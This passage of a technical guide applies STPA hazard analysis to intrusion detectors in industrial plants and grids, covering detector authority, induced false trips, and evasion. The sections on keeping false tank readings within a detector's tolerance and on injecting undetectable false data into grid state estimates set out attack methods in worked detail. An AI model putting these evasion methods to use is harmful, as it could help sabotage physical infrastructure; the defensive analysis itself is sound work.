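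Running the detector inside the PLC shortens the path but exposes the detector to the PLC's weaknesses. *Intrusion Detection and Localization for Networked Embedded Control Systems* (2021) warns that a software attack on a controller can compromise the detector it hosts. The detector can also compete with the control program for computing time, which is why *A multi-layered embedded intrusion detection framework for programmable logic controllers* (2025) measured the delay its detector caused. That detector inspects network packet headers. In the tank's diagram, it would supply feedback about the channel but not the liquid, so it could not replace a check on the level.

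Giraldo and colleagues analyzed what a monitor on the field network, between the PLC and its instruments, can detect. If only the sensor or only the actuator is compromised, a forecasting detector will usually find the mismatch. If only the PLC is compromised, a redundant controller detects it. Neither method works if the sensor is compromised along with the actuator or the PLC. A trustworthy sensor therefore matters most, and Urbina and colleagues had already found that it is easier to attack a sensor undetected than an actuator.

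One remedy is for the detector to compare neighbouring parts of the plant. When Giraldo and colleagues falsified both the sensor and the actuator of one tank, they could raise the level 0.4 m above its target without detection. When the detector also compared the tank with the next stage of the process, they could raise it only 0.1 m above the target undetected.

Another remedy is to tap the raw signal before any computer has processed it. Control Global's *Control system cyber incidents* (2025), a trade column, describes a study at a metals refinery that applied machine learning to data taken straight from the sensors' signal wires. The operators' displays indicated normal performance, but the raw data showed misconfigured valves, failed sensors and badly running pumps. The study covered one site, and the faults were accidental.

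On the tank, a tap at the sensor's end of the wire would expose a level that someone had changed in the PLC, the network or the historian. Subtracting the reported value from the tapped one would reveal the change without a model. The tap would not help if the sensor itself were wrong. Control Global also describes a single sensor at a Florida power plant that fed incorrect data to the turbine controls and set off power swings as far away as New England. A tap on that sensor's wire would have carried the same incorrect data.

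A second instrument on its own path covers this case too. The tank's owners could fit a pressure gauge at the foot of the tank, wired only to the detector, to measure the solution's depth by its weight. CISA recommends training staff to check AI output against alternative sensors, including human senses. At the tank, an operator could check a sight glass.

### Positions at each plant level

CISA's table of AI uses by Purdue level works as a checklist, because it prompts the analyst to look for models at levels the diagram may have left out. Here it is applied to the tank:

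| Purdue level | Uses that CISA lists | Position in the tank's control structure |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Source of training data; finding significant deviations | Level sensor, with an information arrow to the model's training |
| 1: local controllers | Small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection, load balancing and keeping a known safe state | Part of the PLC's process model, a monitor of its commands, or a controller |
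| 2: local supervisory | Finding early signs of equipment anomalies and alerting operators | Feedback to the operator |
| 3: site-wide supervisory | Predicting maintenance from historian data; recommendations to operators | Feedback to the maintenance planner and the operator |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Analysing plant and office data together, including anomaly and threat detection | Feedback to security staff |

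The last row shows that the tank's diagram omits security staff. They may be able to disconnect part of the plant's network, and that command could cut off the operator's view of the plant at a bad moment, so they need their own box in the diagram.

The levels show where a computer sits in the plant, but not who acts on its output. "Local anomaly detection" at level 1 fits three of the four arrangements, each with different unsafe control actions, so the level alone is not enough to place the detector in the control structure.

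CISA also prefers designs in which the plant pushes data out to an AI system that has no standing access back in. The diagram then shows an arrow from the plant to the AI system and none back. This closes a route for intruders, but the AI system can still receive false values from the plant. Some vendors now build AI into their devices and may need an internet connection to run it. A vendor that can update the model remotely is also a controller and belongs in the diagram.

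### Whether DeepSTPA's extra detail pays

*STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveys 31 papers that apply STPA to systems with learned components. The systems were mostly cars, ships, drones and robots, and none was an industrial plant or power grid. Five of the papers considered security. Two modelled how people develop the system, and the other 29 modelled only its operation. Qi and colleagues consider this a serious gap because a learned component's errors may come from its data or training.

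DeepSTPA extends the control structure in two ways. It adds the stages of a model's life (data preparation, training, evaluation and deployment) as control loops in which developers issue commands, and it draws the model's individual layers. Its case study is a car's emergency brake controlled by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from a reward. The life-cycle loops yielded entries such as a developer designing a reward that neglects a secondary goal, and the layers yielded entries such as a filter too large to pick up enough detail.

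Qi and colleagues, who invented DeepSTPA, compared the result with another team's ordinary STPA of emergency braking. They judged that ordinary STPA identified hazards and causes "partially" and DeepSTPA "comprehensively", but they also rated DeepSTPA high on time, cost and complexity, and ordinary STPA low. They did not base these ratings on a count of hazards, and no independent team repeated the analysis.

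For placing a detector, the life-cycle loops seem worth drawing, but the layers do not. An oversized filter is a cause, so it belongs in step four. The remedies Qi and colleagues derive from the layers, such as augmenting the training data, are good practice that a developer could adopt without a hazard analysis. A drawing of the tank model's layers would also not show that all its inputs come through the PLC. *RL-STPA* (2026), a newer adaptation, reinterprets the steps of STPA for trained control policies, so it is more useful for learned process controllers than for detectors.

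*Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) locates the limits on detection in three places: the reference for normal behaviour, the model that produces the residual, and the rules that turn residuals into alarms. A plant can get most of the benefit if the analyst just draws one arrow for each and names who controls it. At the tank, a process engineer might choose the reference period and the alarm limit, while a contractor trains the model.

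### Procedure and common mistakes

To add a detector to an existing control structure, an analyst can proceed as follows:

1. Write down each output of the detector and who or what acts on it. If an alarm goes to the operator and a signal goes to a valve, draw both arrows.
2. Put every command the detector can issue through the four types of unsafe control action. If it issues none, find the existing entries its errors could cause.
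3. Trace each input back to its instrument, naming every device on the way, and mark the devices that the PLC or the operator's alarm also depends on.
4. Give the detector at least one input by a separate path, or record that it cannot contradict the PLC.
5. Add whoever selects the data, trains the model, sets the alarm limit and installs updates.
6. Repeat the analysis with the new diagram. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) treats this as part of STPA whenever the analysis leads to a new controller or warning system.

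A common mistake is to draw the detector outside the loop, as a box labelled "monitoring" beside the plant. Without arrows from the detector to a controller, the diagram doesn't show how its errors could lead to a hazard, so the analyst misses those hazards. Another mistake is to count the detector as a second, independent sensor when it calculates its result from the first sensor's readings.

An analyst can easily leave whoever sets the alarm limit out of the control structure, because that person may adjust the detector only once a year. Suppose the tank's detector adds up the residuals, subtracting 2 millimetres each time so that ordinary noise does not accumulate, and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. With the level reading frozen and the inlet open, each reading adds 8 millimetres to the total. A limit of 4 centimetres produces an alarm on the sixth reading, after one minute.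 If the process engineer raises the limit to 40 centimetres to stop nuisance alarms, the alarm comes on the 51st reading, after eight and a half minutes, which is ten seconds after the float switch acts.

The analyst can then write UCA-24: the process engineer raises the alarm limit while the float switch is out for repair [H-1]. This leaves the operator 90 seconds between the alarm and the overflow instead of nine minutes.

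## Detectors that can trip, isolate or reconfigure equipment

The process engineer in UCA-24 raised an alarm limit to stop nuisance alarms, and as a result a warning came late. A low limit does little harm while the detector can only sound an alarm. Once the detector can shut a valve or open a breaker, every false alarm also disturbs the plant, and an attacker can cause the same disturbance by setting off the alarm on purpose.

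A detector can have one of five levels of authority. At the lowest level, it informs the operator by raising an alarm and leaves the response to them. A detector that advises also recommends a command. One that trips equipment shuts a valve or stops a machine. One that isolates equipment cuts part of the plant off from the rest, for instance by opening a breaker to disconnect a substation from the grid or using a firewall to disconnect a PLC from the network. One that reconfigures equipment keeps the process running under a different controller, sensor or target.

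### Unsafe commands at each level

The tank's detector has the authority to trip once it can close its own motorised valve on the inlet. UCA-16 to UCA-19 covered one context for each way this command can go wrong. The table below adds two contexts and the time left before the hazard. It assumes the valve takes 60 seconds to shut and the pump needs at least 20 centimetres of solution. As before, the level rises 1 millimetre per second with the inlet open and falls at the same rate with it shut.

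| "Close inlet" command | Context | Hazard | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld | UCA-16: level is above 1.3 m and rising | H-1 | 5 minutes at most |
| Withheld | UCA-25: a crew has the inlet pipe open | H-3 | None |
| Given when nothing is wrong | UCA-17: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing | H-2 | 13 minutes at most |
| Too late | UCA-18: level has passed 1.54 m and is rising | H-1 | Under 1 minute |
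| Held too long | UCA-19: level has dropped too low for the pump | H-2 | None |
| Released too soon | UCA-26: level is above 1.0 m and the PLC is still holding its own valve open | H-1 | Under 10 minutes |

If the level reading freezes at 0.95 m while the true level is 1.0 m, the true level passes 1.54 m after nine minutes. With its limit set at 4 centimetres, the detector raises an alarm after one minute. A person or a second instrument then has eight minutes to check the alarm before the valve must start to close, so the need for speed does not by itself justify giving this tank's detector authority to trip without supervision.

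At the other levels the entries are as follows.

| Authority | Detector's command | Withheld when | Given when | Mistimed | Held too long or too briefly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inform | None; the operator responds to the alarm | A cause of UCA-5 | A cause of UCA-6 | A cause of UCA-7 | A cause of UCA-8 |
| Advise | Recommend closing the inlet | UCA-27: level is above 1.3 m and rising [H-1] | UCA-28: level is below 1.0 m and the process is drawing [H-2] | UCA-29: comes too late for the operator to stop the level short of 1.6 m [H-1] | UCA-30: stays on display after the level has dropped too low for the pump [H-2] |
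| Isolate | Disconnect the PLC from the plant network | UCA-31: an intruder is changing the PLC's program [H-1] | UCA-32: level is above 1.3 m and rising [H-1] | UCA-33: comes after the intruder has changed the program [H-1] | UCA-34: ends while the intruder still has access [H-1] |
| Reconfigure | Hand the inlet valve to a spare PLC | UCA-35: the first PLC is holding the inlet open above 1.0 m [H-1] | UCA-36: a crew has the inlet pipe open and the spare has no record of it [H-3] | UCA-37: comes too late to stop the level short of 1.6 m [H-1] | UCA-38: ends before staff have restored the first PLC's program [H-1] |

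In UCA-32, isolation silences the tank's high-level alarm just when the operator needs it, because the alarm sounds on the operator's display and the display gets its reading from the PLC. UCA-32 is easy to overlook because disconnecting a network doesn't seem to affect the process.

The choice between these commands often depends on whether the cause is a fault or an attack. Adepu and Mathur acknowledge that their physical rules cannot distinguish the two. In a survey of practitioners for *Revisiting Anomaly Detection in ICS* (2020), 18 participants had no measure for telling them apart or had never come across a reliable one. Participants described very different responses to faults and attacks, and a plant that identifies an attack may shut down for hours. A detector that reports a worn sensor as an attack can therefore cause a long shutdown when a technician's repair would have been enough.

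### False alarms that an attacker provokes

An attacker who wants to overflow the tank has to deceive the PLC for ten minutes without being noticed. If the detector can close the inlet, the attacker can starve the process with a single false reading. In a loss scenario for UCA-17, that reading puts the level 5 centimetres above the forecast. The detector subtracts its 2-millimetre allowance and adds the remaining 4.8 centimetres to its total. This takes the total over the 4-centimetre limit, so the detector registers a dangerous departure from normal and closes the inlet. The valve, detector and PLC all work as designed, and the attacker does not have to hide anything.

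This is an induced false alarm. *Efficient Cyber Attacks Detection in Industrial Control Systems Using Lightweight Neural Networks* (2019) describes two goals an attacker may have against a detector: to make it classify an anomaly as harmless, or to make it classify many harmless samples as anomalous so that people stop trusting it. If the detector only informs operators, the attacker achieves the second goal when they begin to ignore alarms, an effect Cary and Cebul (2020) also warn of in *Destructive Cyber Operations and Machine Learning*. The first false alarm already does damage when the detector can trip equipment. Repeated false trips can also make operators stop trusting the detector, and one who has reopened the inlet five times in one shift may switch it off.

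Power grids let automatic devices trip equipment long before anyone used learned detectors. A protective relay measures current and voltage on a line or machine and opens a breaker when the readings indicate a fault. The grid dataset used in *CRUPL* (2025) contains three simulated attacks on relays. In one, the attacker sends a false command to open the breaker. In another, the attacker changes the relay's settings so that it does not trip for a real fault. In the third, the attacker induces a false alarm by altering the reported currents and voltages to imitate a valid fault.

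Transformers face a similar threat. A differential relay compares the currents on the two sides of a transformer and trips it if they do not match. *Large Language Models for Detecting Cyberattacks on Smart Grid Protective Relays* (2026) points out that these relays rely on communicated measurements, which an attacker can falsify to disconnect a healthy transformer. It proposes a language model that examines the relay's measurements and shows engineers which moments and phases look suspicious. If an owner also let the model block trips, the model could mistakenly leave a real fault connected, so its authority to block trips would need a separate table in the analysis.

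Intruders have caused shutdowns at real plants, though apparently by accident. Cary and Cebul recount that an instance of the Havex malware, which maps industrial networks, reportedly set off an emergency shutdown at a plant in 2014 and was discovered as a result. In 2017, an error in malware at a Saudi petrochemical site forced a network-connected safety system into its fail-safe state, and the plant shut down. Without the error, the attackers could have caused physical damage. The Saudi shutdown did no lasting harm and exposed the intruder, which shows why owners accept some unnecessary trips.

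### When stopping is not safe

A fail-safe device moves to a safe position when it loses power or its signal. For example, a spring shuts the tank's inlet valve. Whether the position is safe depends on the hazard. A shut inlet prevents an overflow (H-1) but eventually starves the process (H-2).

For equipment that needs cooling, a trip can cause the more serious loss. Consider a hypothetical reactor holding 10 tonnes of a water-like mixture, in which an exothermic reaction (one that gives off heat) releases 500 kilowatts. A detector flags the coolant controller as suspect and shuts the coolant valve. The mixture warms by 0.75 °C per minute at first. If it starts 15 °C below the safe limit, it would reach that limit in 20 minutes at a constant rate. But many reactions run about twice as fast for each 10 °C rise, and on that assumption the mixture reaches the limit in just over 12 minutes and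 keeps heating faster. The safer response is to stop the feed and leave the coolant running, so a single command to "close the valves" is unsuitable for the whole reactor.

The engine stop command in the MARVEL microreactor raised the same difficulty, because stopping the engine could overheat the reactor and continuing to run it could damage the engine. The speed of a command also matters. *Automatic Construction of Statechart-Based Anomaly Detection Models for Multi-Threaded Industrial Control Systems* (2016) cites an attack scenario in which opening or closing major valves too quickly sends a pressure wave, called water hammer, through an entire pipe system. A detector that closes a large valve too quickly could cause water hammer even without an attack. The same paper mentions a German steel mill where hackers disrupted the controls so badly that nobody could shut down a blast furnace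 properly. Shutting down such equipment is a controlled process that a detector cannot replace with one command.

Opening the wrong valve can be even worse. gHale (2026) reports in *Inadvertent Valve Opening Led to Chem Plant Blast* that the US Chemical Safety Board investigated a June 2025 explosion at Shell's plant in Monaca, Pennsylvania. The board found that valves opened inadvertently and let flammable gas flow back into a furnace's firebox, where it exploded. Fifteen workers evacuated, and the damage came to $95 million. The incident involved neither a trip nor a learned component, but an owner who lets a detector reconfigure equipment should check what is on the other side of every valve it can open.

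On a grid, a trip that protects one machine can endanger the rest, as in the blackout of 28 April 2025 in Spain and Portugal. Digital Substation's *How a 90-Second Cascade Blacked Out the Iberian Peninsula*, which summarises the final report from Europe's association of grid operators, describes protection built for individual assets as a factor that spread the collapse. It reports that many generators had overvoltage settings that did not meet the rules, that at least ten trips were non-compliant, and that solar installations smaller than 1 megawatt disconnected in large numbers.

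POWER Magazine adds that some plants tripped instantly, without the delay that would have let a short voltage spike pass. Spain also allowed its 400-kilovolt network to run at up to 435 kilovolts, while generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. This left almost no margin between the permitted voltage and the level at which generators could disconnect, so an attacker would need only a small false increase in the measured voltage to provoke trips.

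*Detection of False Data Injection Attacks (FDIA) on Power Dynamical Systems* (2024) gives an older example, tracing the Northeast Blackout of 1965 to a relay misoperation in Ontario. Savalia (2026), in *3 GW Off PJM, Again*, reports that in 2026 data centres dropped 3 gigawatts of demand from the PJM grid in the eastern United States within seconds, and expects rules requiring large users to ride through brief disturbances. None of these events involved a learned detector, but they show how much damage protective devices with simple thresholds can do when many act together.

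### How often a learned detector trips wrongly

*Protection-Oriented Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Fault Detection in Power Systems* (Oelhaf, Kordowich and colleagues, 2026) tested machine-learning detectors on 9,022 simulated faults on a 90-kilovolt line. Every 2.5 milliseconds, each detector checked a 20-millisecond window of current and voltage for faults. The study set a false-alarm budget of one false indication per 1,000 windows and measured detection at that rate.

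Three detectors scored above 0.999 on the usual summary score, where 1 is perfect, yet they raised at least one false indication after the fault had ended in 11% to 17% of episodes. A simple current-based reference did so in 19%. Each episode contains several hundred overlapping windows, so a detector has many chances to trip falsely even if its error rate per window is small.

The team also tightened the budget. The table compares gradient-boosted trees, a model that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, with a neural network that takes the raw waveforms as input.

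| Budget: false indications per window | Episodes with a false indication after the fault (trees / network) | Fault windows missed (trees / network) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.3% / 12.7% | 0.007% / 0.008% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.6% / 2.1% | 0.195% / 0.039% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% / 0.3% | 1.575% / 3.128% |

The middle row looks like the best trade-off for the neural network, with about a sixth as many episodes having a false indication and still very few missed fault windows. The bottom row is less certain because the team set its thresholds using between zero and three false indications. A missed window may only delay a trip, since both models caught every fault within 40 milliseconds at the loosest budget.

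Real false-trip rates could be higher than these because the dataset has no disturbances without faults, such as switching operations or the surge when a transformer is energised, which are the events most likely to resemble a fault. Blakely found a similar gap at a real plant, where 96.4% of the labelled data came from steady operation and none from startup, shutdown or trouble. An owner with such data can't use it to measure the false-alarm rate in those periods, when an unnecessary trip may do the most harm.

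Physical rules can do better where the physics is simple. Adepu and Mathur observed no false alarms from their rules during normal operation of the SWaT water testbed, although they do not claim that false alarms are impossible.

A budget also has to account for how rarely real attacks occur. The tank's detector makes 8,640 checks a day. At one false trip per 10,000 checks, it would close the inlet wrongly about 315 times a year. If a real attack or serious sensor fault came once in ten years, the plant would have more than 3,000 false trips for each correct one. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the Australian cyber agency that co-wrote the December 2025 guidance, advise owners to compare the expected false positives with the base rate of true ones.

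### Automatic responders for ships and reactors

Speed is the best argument for automatic action. The detectors in the grid study needed a median of 1.3 to 1.8 milliseconds to indicate a fault, not counting communication and breaker delays. No operator can react that fast, and experienced operators on the Ancona rig took about four minutes just to notice a false reading. Another argument is that trained staff may be absent. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (Wilson, Menzies and colleagues, 2024) notes that a ship at sea may have no trained cyber personnel aboard.

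In one experiment, software defenders trained by reinforcement learning on a simulated ship's control system could contain an infected component, clean it, restore it or wait. Containing a component stops the infection spreading but also takes the component out of service. When the alert system caught only 75% of infections, the defenders still won more than 97.5% of episodes. The experiment tested missed alerts but not false ones.

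*Applying Action Masking and Curriculum Learning Techniques to Improve Data Efficiency* (Wilson, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) tested a learned defender with false alerts. In the hardest setting, each component had a 3% chance of a false alert at every step, a quarter of real alerts never arrived, some came late, and a quarter of the defender's actions failed. The defender's average score fell from 0.977 in the easiest setting, close to the best possible, to −2.791 in the hardest. A short list of rules written with a security expert scored 0.988 and −1.895 in the same two settings. Because several conditions changed at once, the results don't show how much of the fall came from false alerts.

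Training on progressively harder settings, together with action masking, raised the learned defender's score in the hard setting to 0.137. Action masking removes invalid commands from the defender's choices at each step. Wilson, Holmes and colleagues used it mainly to speed up training, but suggest it could also exclude commands on safety grounds.

In *Reinforcement Learning based Autonomous Cyber Attack Response in Nuclear Power Plants*, Vaddi, Zhao and Smidts (2022) studied the system that feeds water to a reactor's steam generator. A main computer normally controls it using three kinds of sensor. The defender can replace the sensors with an approximate model and hand control to a backup computer, then to a human operator. The defender cannot undo any of these switches within an episode. The attacker can compromise the sensors or whichever computer is in use.

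The team assigned each state a probability of core damage: 1 in 100,000 in normal operation, 1 in 1,000 when a component in use is compromised, and 1 in 10,000 in the most defensive state, which uses manual control and the approximate model. The defensive state cannot be attacked, but it is more prone to error. The learned strategies came from 500,000 simulated episodes of a game between the two sides.

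When the defender moves first, its best first move is to abandon the sensors before the attacker has touched them. The team justifies this by assuming that someone has already discovered an intrusion in the network. The model therefore contains no false alarms, which an owner would need to know about before letting the defender act.

By the team's figures, moving to the most defensive state lowers the core-damage probability by 9 in 10,000 if the alarm is genuine and a component is compromised, but raises it by 9 in 100,000 if the alarm is false. Assuming the plant spends equally long in each state, the move therefore reduces risk on average only if more than roughly one alarm in eleven is genuine. A detector with the tank's 3,000 false trips for each correct one would fall far short of that.

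In the version where the attacker moves first, the attacker compromises the main computer, the defender switches to the backup, the attacker compromises that too, and the defender switches to manual control. This suggests that an intruder could force the same switches just by faking convincing signs of compromise. The reactor would end up in a mode with up to ten times the normal assumed risk, although every computer was still healthy.

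These responders still exist only in simulation. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026) draws on a November 2025 workshop to set out good practice for the simulators in which researchers train such agents, including agents for critical infrastructure. Its subject is still how a simulator should correspond to a real network, and both the reactor strategy and the ship defenders depend on that correspondence.

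Another argument against automatic action is the harm it can do when the detector is wrong. *Performance and Resilience of Cyber-Physical Control Systems with Reactive Attack Mitigation* (2019) notes that protective responses generally reduce performance, so an aggressive detector reduces it even when there is no attack. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further, claiming that false positives in power grids and water plants can disrupt operations as much as attacks do. Its system restricts which actions the software can take and reserves human attention for decisions with the largest operational impact. The reported drop in false positives was measured on laboratory network data, so the system may perform differently in a plant.

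### What the December 2025 guidance requires

The fourth principle of the guidance from CISA and its partners, on oversight and failsafes, makes humans ultimately responsible for functional safety, the protection of people and equipment from physical harm. The agencies distinguish passive AI systems, whose recommendations can go through a plant's existing change procedure, from active ones, which influence control directly. They urge caution with active systems because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where AI updates control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to create points where a person can intervene.

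The agencies want AI systems to "fail gracefully without disrupting critical operations." They advise owners to document how to bypass or replace the AI system, add the new failure states it introduces to their safety and incident procedures, and set thresholds for returning to conventional automation or manual control. They also advise logging the system's inputs and outputs under a separate identity, so that investigators can tell its commands from a person's. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions."

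The guidance gives no scale of authority and no acceptable false-trip rate. The agencies recommend manual control as one fallback, but they also warn that relying on AI erodes the manual skills operators would need for it. An owner who chooses manual control should therefore have operators run the process by hand regularly, and the analyst should add an unsafe control action for a handover to an operator who is out of practice.

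### Limits on what the detector may do

An owner can choose among several designs between a detector that only advises and one that can trip equipment without restriction. The tank example shows what each design would gain and what new scenario it would create.

Requiring independent confirmation removes the easiest way to induce a false trip. If the detector can close the inlet only when a separate pressure gauge at the foot of the tank also reads more than 1.1 m, a false reading from the level sensor produces an alarm but no trip. In the frozen-reading attack, the gauge passes 1.1 m after 100 seconds, well within the nine-minute deadline. To cause a false trip, the attacker must now falsify the gauge as well. The attacker could also disable the gauge so that the detector cannot act (UCA-16), so losing the gauge's signal should raise its own alarm.

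Oelhaf and colleagues mention a simpler kind of confirmation, in which the detector trips only after getting the same result in several windows. This would filter out brief disturbances but would delay the trip slightly. It gives little protection against deliberate forgery, because an attacker who can falsify one window can usually falsify the next.

A bounded action limits the harm from a wrong decision. Instead of shutting the inlet, the detector could throttle it from 4 litres per second to 2, which matches the pump's outflow. If the PLC is holding its own valve open on a false reading, the level stops rising. If the alarm is false, the process still gets its full supply. The design fails if the pump stops, because an inflow of 2 litres per second with no outflow raises the level as fast as before. To handle that case, the detector would need the pump's true state from a source other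 than the PLC, and permission to shut the inlet fully when the pump is off.

A time limit makes a trip expire unless the operator confirms it. Suppose the detector can hold the inlet shut for five minutes without confirmation. A false trip from 1.0 m then lowers the level to 0.7 m, still far above the level the pump needs. In the frozen-reading attack, the detector trips after one minute, when the level is 1.06 m, and the level falls to 0.76 m before the inlet reopens. If nobody has responded, the tank takes another 14 minutes to fill to the rim, ignoring the time the valve takes to move. The temporary trip doubles the time to an overflow, from 10 minutes to 20. If the operator never responds, a single trip only delays the overflow, so this design suits a staffed plant better than a remote one.

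Limiting the detector to one automatic closure per hour prevents forged alarms from starving the tank, since the PLC can recover the lost 30 centimetres in five minutes. An attacker could still use up the hour's one closure with a false alarm and then begin the real attack, when the detector could only inform operators. The limit must therefore not apply to the float switch, whose separate valve is the tank's SIS.

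On a grid, limiting each device separately would not be enough. The trips in Spain and Portugal each disconnected only one installation, but there were enough of them to cause harm. If many substations ran the same learned detector, one misleading disturbance could trigger all of them at once. A security constraint would cap the total generation or load that these detectors may disconnect within a given period, and a controller that monitors the whole network would have to enforce it. That controller needs its own row in the table, because it could also prevent a disconnection that a real fault requires.

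## False sensor readings that stay within the detector's tolerance

To overflow the tank, an attacker has to let the liquid rise without triggering the detector. Every detector that compares readings with a forecast must accept some difference between them, because sensors are noisy and models are inexact. The attacker keeps the false reading within that accepted difference.

### How a detector scores a reading

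At each sample k, the detector computes a residual, r(k). Urbina and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test on it. A stateless test raises an alarm when a single residual exceeds a fixed threshold, and keeps no memory of earlier ones. A stateful test also counts past residuals, for example in a cumulative sum:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + |r(k)| − b)

S starts at zero, and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit. Engineers set the tolerance b slightly above the average size of a normal residual, so that S keeps falling back to zero. The tank's detector has worked this way so far, with a tolerance of 2 millimetres and a limit of 4 centimetres.

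A fixed threshold is easier to evade than the cumulative sum. Suppose the tank's alarm sounds for any residual above 1 centimetre. With the inlet open, the model forecasts a rise of 1 centimetre per reading, so a frozen reading leaves a residual of exactly 1 centimetre. No alarm sounds, and the tank overflows after ten minutes. The cumulative sum detects the same frozen reading in one minute. Most of the earlier detectors that Urbina and colleagues surveyed used stateless tests such as the fixed threshold.

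### What the tolerance hides on the tank

Suppose b is 1 millimetre and an attacker keeps each reported level 1 millimetre below the forecast. Ignoring noise, every residual is 1 millimetre, which the tolerance cancels, so S stays at zero. Each forecast starts from the previous reported level, which was already false, so the errors add up.

After 300 samples, or 50 minutes, the reported level is 0.3 m below the true one. The PLC has kept the reported level near 1.0 m, so the true level is about 1.3 m. The high-level alarm should sound at that level, but it doesn't because it uses the same false reading. The float switch acts after 83 minutes. If it fails, the tank overflows after 100 minutes.

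| Tolerance b | Hides 0.3 m after | True level reaches the float switch after | Reaches the rim after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 mm | 25 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 1 mm | 50 minutes | 83 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 0.25 mm | 200 minutes | 333 minutes | 400 minutes |

The attacker can also start with a reading that is 4.1 centimetres too low, which brings S to the alarm limit of 4 centimetres without exceeding it and shortens the 100 minutes to about 93.

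A smaller tolerance gives more time but causes more false alarms. Suppose the residual's ordinary noise has a standard deviation of 1 millimetre, so that the average size of a residual is about 0.8 millimetres. With b at 1 millimetre, S loses more than it gains and false alarms are extremely rare. With b at 0.25 millimetres, S gains about 0.55 millimetres per sample and passes the 4-centimetre limit about every 12 minutes, nearly 120 times a day, even when nothing is wrong. Raising the limit would only make the false alarms less frequent. To use the smaller tolerance, the owners would need a sensor with noise of about 0.3 millimetres.

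A sum that kept the sign of each residual would handle random noise better, because the noise averages out, but it would still have to tolerate steady errors in the model. If a pump removes 2.2 litres per second when the model assumes 2, the level drops by an extra 1 millimetre per sample, and the false reading produces the same residual. The tolerance therefore limits how fast the hidden error grows but not how large it becomes.

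### Worst undetected harm against false alarms

Urbina and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the model, the test and the limit, and adjusts the false readings whenever the defender changes a setting. By definition, the detector catches none of these attacks, so its detection rate is no use for judging it. For each setting, they instead measure the most an undetected attacker can move a chosen variable per unit of time, and the average time between false alarms. One detector is better than another if it allows less deviation for the same time between false alarms. They use the time between false alarms instead of a false alarm rate because the rate doesn't show how often the detector makes a decision.

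They tried the measure on the SWaT testbed. In one stage, the PLC closes a tank's inlet when the reported level reaches 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. To cause an overflow, an attacker must make the reported level lag the real level by 0.3 m before the PLC closes the inlet. They ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. A fixed threshold prevented an overflow only when it was set so low that false alarms became frequent. A cumulative-sum detector prevented it with one false alarm every 170 minutes on average.

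That setting means about eight false alarms a day. An operator might tolerate that many, but they would rule out giving the detector authority to trip. The 170-minute figure comes from only eight hours of normal running, so it rests on about three false alarms. The attack also had a natural end, when the reported level reached 0.8 m, whereas the illustrative tank's drift has no such end because the PLC holds the reported level at its target indefinitely.

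A better model can slow an attacker. In another stage of SWaT, a pH below 5 damages the filter membranes. A linear model with a cumulative sum had caught every simple attack tested, but an attacker who adapted to a linear model could push the pH below 5 in under three minutes. The attacker needed more than five minutes against the best nonlinear model, which was fitted to the plant's data. Given enough time, the attacker could succeed against any of the models.

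In simulations of grid frequency, a controller that responds to accumulated as well as current error corrected the effect of a manipulated actuator, but not the effect of false sensor readings, because it was correcting towards the false value.

### False data in a grid's state estimate

A grid's control centre cannot measure everything it needs, so it estimates the state of the grid, mainly the voltage angle at each bus (a junction of lines), from many meters. In the simplified linear model that Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, analysed, the measurements z depend on the state x:

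z = Hx + e

The matrix H comes from the layout of the grid and the impedances of its lines, and e is meter error. There are more meters than unknowns, so the centre computes the best-fitting state, with a matrix W that gives accurate meters more weight:

x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

The control centre then calculates the residual z − Hx̂, the part of the measurements that no state of the grid can explain. If the size of the residual exceeds a threshold, the centre concludes that some meter is wrong.

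Suppose an attacker adds Hc to the measurements, where c is any chosen error in the state. The new estimate is

(HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + (HᵀWH)⁻¹(HᵀWH)c = x̂ + c

and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The Hc terms cancel. The estimate is wrong by exactly c, and the residual is the same as before.

In a hypothetical case, a line with negligible losses has a meter at each end, and both report a flow of 100 megawatts. If someone changes one report to 120, the best fit is 110 and each reading is off by 10, which may raise an alarm. If someone changes both to 120, the fit is 120 and the residual is zero, because the false readings match a possible state of the grid.

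The attacker on the tank had to stay within the detector's tolerance, but the false data here uses none of it, so lowering the threshold does not help. Liu and colleagues found that an attacker who also uses the tolerance can introduce a larger error.

The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever operators switch equipment out for maintenance, and has to alter every meter for which Hc is not zero. Liu and colleagues point out that this information is normally available only at control centres, and that many meters are in protected substations. However, in a test system with 300 buses and 1,122 meters, changing ten meters was enough in most cases to put a chosen error into one variable.

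The linear model is only an approximation. *Interpretable Cyber-Physical Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (Hoque, Sharif and colleagues, 2026) shows that false data built on the linear model generally leaves traces in the full nonlinear estimator that operators use, but false data built on the full model leaves none. On a simulated 14-bus grid, false data of the latter type shifted the estimate of one angle by 4 degrees while the estimator's error score stayed at 43.6, and no snapshot was flagged.

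### Recent detectors for false grid data

Hoque and colleagues trained a random forest detector on each of three sets of inputs and compared the results at a target false alarm rate of 5%. The network features covered the structure and timing of messages, and the physical features were the residuals.

| Inputs | Attack that changes message patterns | Crude change of values | False data of the form Hc |
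|---|---|---|---|
| Network features | 100% | 6% | 6% |
| Residuals | 6% | 99% | 7% |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 6% |

A detection rate of 6% or 7% is no better than chance, because the detector raises alarms on normal data about as often. Combining the two sources covers the first two kinds of attack, but neither source contains any trace of the third, so a better model with the same inputs would not detect it either.

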